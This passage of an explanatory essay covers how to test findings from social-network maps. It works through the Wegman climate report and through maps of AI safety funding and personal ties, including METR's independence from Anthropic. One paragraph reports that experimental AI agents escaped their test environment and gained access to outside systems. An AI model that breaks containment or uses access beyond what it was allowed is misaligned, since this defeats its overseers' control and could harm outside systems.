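Assuming that the women named nobody was worse than leaving them out. Assuming that every friendship was mutual came closer than using the 42% figure, which seems the most realistic choice because it was the rate at which the other women's friendships were mutual. One example can't show which method is best in general, but it shows why a mapmaker should try more than one and report all the results.

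Leaving people out can also skew the results. *A Comparison Study of Tie Non-response Treatments in Social Networks Analysis* tested four methods on ties that were not missing at random. Using only complete cases gave the worst estimates of degree, with unacceptably large errors in groups of 150 and 250 people.

### Removing and adding ties on a real map

Mapmakers can estimate how far errors have shifted a ranking without having the true network. In *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, Martin and Niemeyer (2019) propose applying the suspected error to the map again. If mapmakers think that 10% of ties are missing at random, they can delete another 10% at random, compare the new ranking with the old one, and repeat this many times. The average change is an estimate of how far the original ranking is from the true one.

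Martin and Niemeyer tested this in experiments where they knew the true network, and it usually worked well with 10% of the data missing. With 30% missing, it still worked for degree and for PageRank, another relative of eigenvector centrality. It was less reliable for small or sparse networks, especially for eigenvector centrality. This is a limitation because maps of AI safety are often sparse.

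Deleting ties also can't reveal every kind of error. On the map of F and its three grantees, F already has the highest possible betweenness, so deleting ties can only lower its score or leave it the same. The mapmaker would have to add ties to learn that the score was too high.

Where the added ties go can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a funder has ten grantees with no recorded ties to one another. The funder's betweenness is 1.0, and the mapmaker adds five personal ties in two different ways:

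- **Spread out**, with each grantee sharing a house with one other. The funder's betweenness falls to 0.89.
- **Concentrated**, with one grantee a close friend of five others. It falls to 0.78, because the popular grantee now also connects those five friends to one another.

Density rises from 0.18 to 0.27 in both cases. If the popular grantee is friends with all nine others, the funder's betweenness falls to 0.40, the same as the grantee's. A headline naming the funder as the one holding the group together would then be wrong, or at best half right.

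Random additions would rarely produce such a concentrated pattern on a large map, so a mapmaker should run both versions, especially if the finding is about one person or funder.

### A procedure for testing a finding

1. **Write down the finding and what would overturn it** before running any tests. "This funder has the highest betweenness" is testable, but "this funder is influential" isn't.
2. **Use at least three boundary rules**, such as staff of listed organisations, authors with at least two safety papers, and anyone who meets either rule. Kossinets suggests a stricter test for a map of one organisation: follow ties outside it for as many steps as separate the two most distant people inside. That could take in most of AI safety, so going one or two steps out is more realistic.
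3. **Remove people and ties**, first at random and then starting with the best connected. Try 10%, 20% and 30%, with at least several hundred random runs at each level.
4. **Add people the map may have missed.** Include some with few ties and some with many, such as a grantmaker or a professor who taught several people on the map.
5. **Add plausible personal ties**, both at random and concentrated among central people. If a survey of one organisation found that 5% of pairs were close friends, try 2%, 5% and 10%. These ties are for calculation only and should never appear on a published map.
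6. **Correct density by the detection rate** if there is a credible estimate for each group. Use the highest and lowest plausible rates as well as the best guess.
7. **Compare the result with a null model and with another group** mapped by the same rules.
8. **Report the range of results**, including the tests that the finding failed.

The null model in the seventh step can't correct for missing data. It rewires the same incomplete records, so if the press has reported more of the Anthropic founders' ties than other people's, the founders will have too many ties in the randomised version as well.

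A comparison group can help with this, but only if the source misses about the same share of ties in both groups. Another field of machine learning would be a reasonable comparison for co-authorship. It would be a poor one for shared houses if its researchers rarely write about where they live, because the same search method could then miss a larger share of their ties.

The range in the final step covers only the possibilities the mapmaker tried, some of which may be much less likely than others, so it isn't a confidence interval. It is better to describe the tests, as in this invented example: "The funder ranked first by betweenness under two of three boundary rules. It stayed first in 91% of runs with 10% of ties removed, but in only 48% of runs that added personal ties among the best-connected people." A reader could fairly conclude from these results that the funder is probably important,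 but not that it is the most central organisation in the field.

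## Checking a published map

Readers of a published map usually can't rerun its calculations, but they can find most of the serious problems by asking seven questions in this order:

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Showing that two groups share a funder takes much less evidence than showing that one directs the other.
2. **Who is on the map, and by what rule?**
3. **What counts as a tie?** A marriage, a grant and an account on the same forum are very different things to draw with the same line.
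4. **Which sources did the mapmaker use, and whose ties do they record best?**
5. **Would the selection have produced the result whatever the facts were?**
6. **What is the comparison?** It could be another field, a rival group or a null model.
7. **Did the mapmaker search equally hard for everyone's personal ties?**

The claim comes first because the same map can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. If the answer to the fifth question is yes, the reader can reject that finding immediately, but other findings from the map may still be sound.

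### The Wegman report

The best-known precedent comes from climate science. In the late 1990s, Michael Mann and two colleagues published the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures with a sharp rise at the end. Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives wanted to know whether criticisms of the graph were valid, and the statistician Edward Wegman formed a small group to find out. *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the ‘Hockey Stick’ Global Climate Reconstruction*, by Wegman, Scott and Said, mostly discusses the graph's statistics but also maps who had written papers with whom.

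They concluded that researchers who reconstruct past temperatures were "tightly coupled", that their separate studies might be less independent than they looked, and that peer review had not been independent enough.

Wegman and colleagues built the main map of 43 people by looking up Mann in a database of engineering abstracts, finding 42 co-authors, and drawing the ties among them. Mann therefore had a tie to everyone else, as the starting person in an ego network always does. Those 42 ties account for 4.7% of the 903 possible pairs, however the other 42 people are connected. Wegman and colleagues even gave Mann's "high degree of centrality" as a reason for starting with him.

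The economist John Quiggin objected the same month in *Adventures in social network analysis* (John Q, 2006). In his summary, the first finding was that Mann had written a paper with each of his co-authors. He also examined a "clique" of seven researchers, including Mann, who were all tied to one another. All seven had co-written the same 13-author paper in 2003, and that paper alone creates 78 ties.

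One commenter defended the map, saying that Wegman and colleagues had openly called the data "Mann centric" and were only explaining to a general audience why Mann had so many ties. That is true of the section on the network. But the executive summary reports that at least 43 authors had direct ties to Mann (it should be 42) and immediately suggests that researchers in the area are closely connected. A member of Congress who read only the summary would have taken the number as evidence of close connections across the field.

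Wegman and colleagues also made a better map, of the 75 people who had published most often on past temperatures, a boundary rule that doesn't refer to Mann. He was still highly central, but so were several others, including one researcher with no direct tie to him. One group of five was "completely isolated" from everyone else. Quiggin read the map as showing that the field had several leading research groups, some close to Mann's and some not. *Hockey Stick Hokum*, a Wall Street Journal editorial from the time, described the most frequently published climatologists as "insular and close-knit".

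Neither map records who reviewed whose papers. Wegman and colleagues argued that editors look for reviewers among people who publish on the same topic, so in a small field they will often pick an author's friends. That is plausible, but checking it would require the journals' reviewer records. Kathleen Carley, an expert on network analysis, said of a later journal version, in remarks quoted by LSE, "No data is provided to support this argument."

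The report's strongest evidence for a lack of independence is shared data, not co-authorship. Wegman and colleagues listed the tree rings and other natural records behind 12 major temperature studies and found that many of the studies used the same ones. Two studies that share most of their data aren't independent checks on each other, even if their authors have never met.

There was no comparison with another field either. When the same commenter asked for one, Quiggin replied that his area of economics looked similar, except that its research groups were smaller. Nobody mapped the critics. Said had been Wegman's student, so a map of the report's own authors would have included a tie that the report would presumably have mentioned.

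#### The retraction

A statistics journal published a version of the network analysis by Said, Wegman and two others in 2008 and retracted it in 2011. According to LSE's commentary, the retraction "fatally undermined" the credibility of the whole Wegman report.

According to the retraction notice, printed in full in *Journal Retracts Disputed Network Analysis Paper on Climate* (2011), the article used other people's writing without sufficient attribution. The first page and a half included passages from Wikipedia and two textbooks. Nothing in the notice concerns the choice of authors or the conclusions about peer review.

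*Climate study gets pulled over plagiarism* (2011) reports that the lawyer for Wegman and Said denied that either had ever plagiarised, and that Wegman blamed a student's copying. One committee at Wegman's university later reprimanded him for plagiarism, but another found no misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *Climate science critic Wegman reprimanded by one university committee*.

Copied text and a bad boundary rule are separate faults. Even if every borrowed sentence had been in quotation marks, Mann would still have been in the middle of the map because it started with him. Quiggin (2011) treated the two faults separately when he wrote about the retraction, repeating his point from 2006 before discussing the plagiarism. Someone who rejects the map only because the journal withdrew the article is right to reject it, but for the wrong reason, and won't notice the same boundary mistake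 in a map whose introduction contains no copied text.

### Weiss-Blatt's funding map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, has spent years tracing who funds groups that warn about AI. In her map from autumn 2026, she puts the funding of the "AI existential risk ecosystem" at about $2.88 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

That would be about $2 billion from one organisation, which is strong evidence of concentrated funding. Other reporting supports this. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding depended on AI companies' stock market listings.

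Totals of this kind vary a lot, because people count different things:

| Count | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt, as of November 2025 | Over $1 billion | Efforts by a few donors to study or reduce existential risk from AI |
| Weiss-Blatt, autumn 2026 | About $2.88 billion | The "AI existential risk ecosystem" |
| Bull Moose Project | $5.9 billion, plus $37.8 billion pledged | Spending by a "tight network of donors" around Coefficient Giving |
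| Part of the Bull Moose total | Over $611 million | Candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations |

The last two rows come from a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative political group. The New York Post used them to show that "doomers have been spending a fortune". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that quotes the newspaper's story, calls the story "deceptive". There is reason to be careful with the figures, since the $611 million is only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds a great deal of work unrelated to AI. Its 2026 budget for the charities GiveWell recommends is $1 billion, which is more than the total in the last row.

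The second question matters most for Weiss-Blatt's 71%, since a list built from Coefficient Giving's own grants would guarantee that funder a large share. Fortune (2025) describes her earlier work as documenting hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, so she seems to have chosen those groups by their views rather than their funders. But choosing groups by their views can also affect the figure, because it can leave out safety researchers who have no position on regulation and whose money comes from a university or a company.

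The word "ecosystem" can also cover more than readers expect. One of the smaller funders on Weiss-Blatt's map is Macroscopic Ventures. According to the wiki page *Macroscopic Ventures*, it gave about $30 million in 2025, and its aims include improving the welfare of AI systems. Someone can support that aim without expecting AI to kill anyone. The sum is about 1% of her total, so it hardly affects the result, but a reader should check whether the larger funders' grants raise the same problem.

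David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. That is a different claim, which a list of grants can't establish. The money may have changed what people think, or donors and the public may have become worried for the same reasons. Telling these apart would take evidence about public opinion, such as whether distrust grew faster among people who had read or watched something the donors paid for.

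Personal ties would add almost nothing to a claim about total funding, but they could matter to a claim about a single grant if the person who approved it was close to the person who received it.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

Wang (2026) makes a more ambitious claim in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. The article alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

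Much of the evidence concerns an open letter. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped their test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the letter, which asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

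Wang traces the nonprofits Guidelight and Encode AI to effective altruism. One of Guidelight's leaders has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015, spoke at one of its conferences in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Guidelight's other leader worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to a political committee. Wang links Encode AI to the movement through its financial supporters.

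This is decent evidence that people with a history in effective altruism helped to organise the letter, but the backgrounds of the 1,300 people who signed it would need a separate check. The coordination wasn't secret, because the letter acknowledged "organizational support from two independent nonprofits".

Several of the ties are weaker than they look:

- **Longview** received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and Guidelight's leader worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. The money arrived before he did.
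- **The Roots of Progress Institute** promotes technological progress, which makes it an odd link in a chain about slowing technology down. Wang calls its founder a "fellow effective altruist" without giving a rule for who counts as one.
- **The political donation** leads to Anthropic in three steps. The committee gets most of its money from a group called Public First, which gets most of its money from Anthropic.

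Three steps can connect almost any two people in a field. If everyone has ten ties and no two of a person's contacts overlap, each person can reach 910 others within three steps. Real contacts overlap a lot, so the number would be lower, but a mapmaker who is free to choose the route can usually find one between two people.

Wang also points out that Anthropic is among the top contributors to two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, who each introduced an AI bill two days after the disclosure. Readers should know about the donations, but the same two men had led the House task force on AI in 2024, which gives them another reason to act quickly and gives any AI company a reason to donate to them. The obvious comparison is with members who follow AI closely and take no money from Anthropic.

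A reader can also compare the map with one of the other side's donors. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, launched with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A map that started from those donors would also show a few rich people connected to a lot of political activity. Concentrated money alone is therefore not enough to tell a conspiracy from ordinary American politics, though the comparison doesn't clear the safety side of suspicion, since Hashim and Irwin describe its committees as a major funding force by October.

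Wang writes that the nonprofits share "close, personal relationships" with effective altruism, but traces Guidelight's leaders through formal ties, namely jobs and political donations. Evidence of friendships could show that the organisers knew and trusted one another, but not that they acted with premeditation. A reader checking for premeditation should look for messages or plans from before July 21.

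### The "Anthropic Network"

Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), makes the most specific accusation of the three. It concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's.

Bass argues that METR can't judge Anthropic independently, for these reasons:

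1. Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. They were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.
2. Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of the organisations around METR.
3. METR therefore depends on Anthropic's success.
4. The same funders pay for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, so the network also spreads the fear that creates demand for evaluators.

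The underlying concern is reasonable. If a foundation's wealth depends on one company, the people it funds may hesitate to harm that company, even if nobody asks them to hold back. The concern also applies to work on Anthropic's competitors. Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is Moskovitz, funds the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's breach, and readers of that investigation should know that he owns Anthropic shares.

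But Bass also writes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", which the chain he describes doesn't support. METR gains from a higher share price only if the foundation sells or borrows against its shares, gives more to AI safety as a result, and passes some of the increase to METR. Each of these steps weakens the incentive. A reader could check whether METR gained by looking at how its income changed while the shares rose 15-fold.

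The choice of whom to include also determines part of the conclusion. Bass connects METR and Tarbell because the same organisations fund both, so it would be circular to treat their common funding as a discovery about the network. His statement that the people "just shuffle between organizations" is more useful because anyone could test it by counting how many METR staff have worked at Anthropic and comparing this with how many bank supervisors have worked at banks.

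The accusation is also hard to disprove. An accuser can say that METR is protecting its funder's investment if it plays down the danger from Anthropic's models, and that it is feeding the fear that keeps the money coming if it plays the danger up. A reader should ask what METR could publish that would count as evidence of independence.

METR's publications since then are mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is some evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic, though one disagreement doesn't prove that it always would.

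A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates a problem that no map of money or friendships would show. METR stated that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other AI developers. That may well be true, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the redactions, but outsiders still can't check the reasoning. Anthropic controls both METR's access and what METR may publish, and would do so even if the two had no financial or social ties.

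Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, gives more weight to this lack of authority and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever power METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks that by this standard METR might have to withdraw altogether.

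These personal ties add more to the case than the share price does, because they could affect the individuals who write an assessment. Readers need to know whether anyone who worked on a particular review was close to someone whose work it covered, and whether that person stepped aside. METR's general statement doesn't include this information. It also doesn't show that METR has more such ties than other evaluators, which may have ties they haven't disclosed. Treating the disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing would discourage other evaluators from disclosing theirs.

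Critics disagree about what the network is for. Wang sees effective altruists organising a slowdown, while Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that they have grown too close to AI companies. Both can cite the same shared money and staff as evidence, because a tie doesn't show who influences whom.

### When defenders widen the boundary

Defenders of AI safety can misuse a map's boundary as easily as critics can. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that critics of the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

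This is a fair reply to someone who says only effective altruists worry about AI. It doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's point about funding, because there can be one dominant funder even if millions of people are worried. It also doesn't fully answer Sacks, who already accepts that the public distrusts AI but claims that donors caused the distrust.

Widening the boundary clearly changes funding shares. The table starts from Weiss-Blatt's total and adds invented amounts for other spending, such as what companies and governments pay for safety research.

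| Other spending added | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| $1 billion | 53% |
| $2.88 billion | 36% |
| $10 billion | 16% |

Coefficient Giving gives the same $2 billion in every row. A defender could choose the last row and a critic the first, both with correct arithmetic. Reporting the range would be more honest than reporting either row alone, as long as it's clear what each row includes. The total should include AI companies' own spending if the question is who pays for research inside those companies, but not if the question is who pays the independent groups that are supposed to check them.

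The denominator can be even larger. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive estimates that newly rich donors might give around $40 billion a year, and says this would be less than 10% of American philanthropy. That comparison made sense because the question was about American philanthropy. It would be misleading in an argument about AI safety, because most of that philanthropy, such as gifts to churches and hospitals, is irrelevant there.

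The chief executive also described Anthropic's donors as just a bunch of individuals, and said nobody knew how much of their money would go through Coefficient Giving. If they make their own decisions, funding could become less concentrated. But many of them work or worked at the same company and hold its shares, so counting them as separate donors would overstate their independence.

Critics sometimes draw wide boundaries too, to make the group look powerful. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, describes an "EA formation" that runs through philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. Its members are the people its ideas have shaped, and Rao says that arguing about membership is beside the point. This definition is reasonable for a history of ideas, but nobody could use it to count people or measure density. Rao's blog published guest posts by rationalists, and a well-known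 rationalist once put it on a map of the community, so a rule as loose as the Stanford Review's would include Rao, a critic of the movement.

Someone who wants to show that AI safety doesn't depend on one funder could list the organisations that evaluate AI companies or advise governments, and work out how many could still pay their staff a year after Coefficient Giving stopped its grants. That would be a better test than measuring the funder's share against a larger total.
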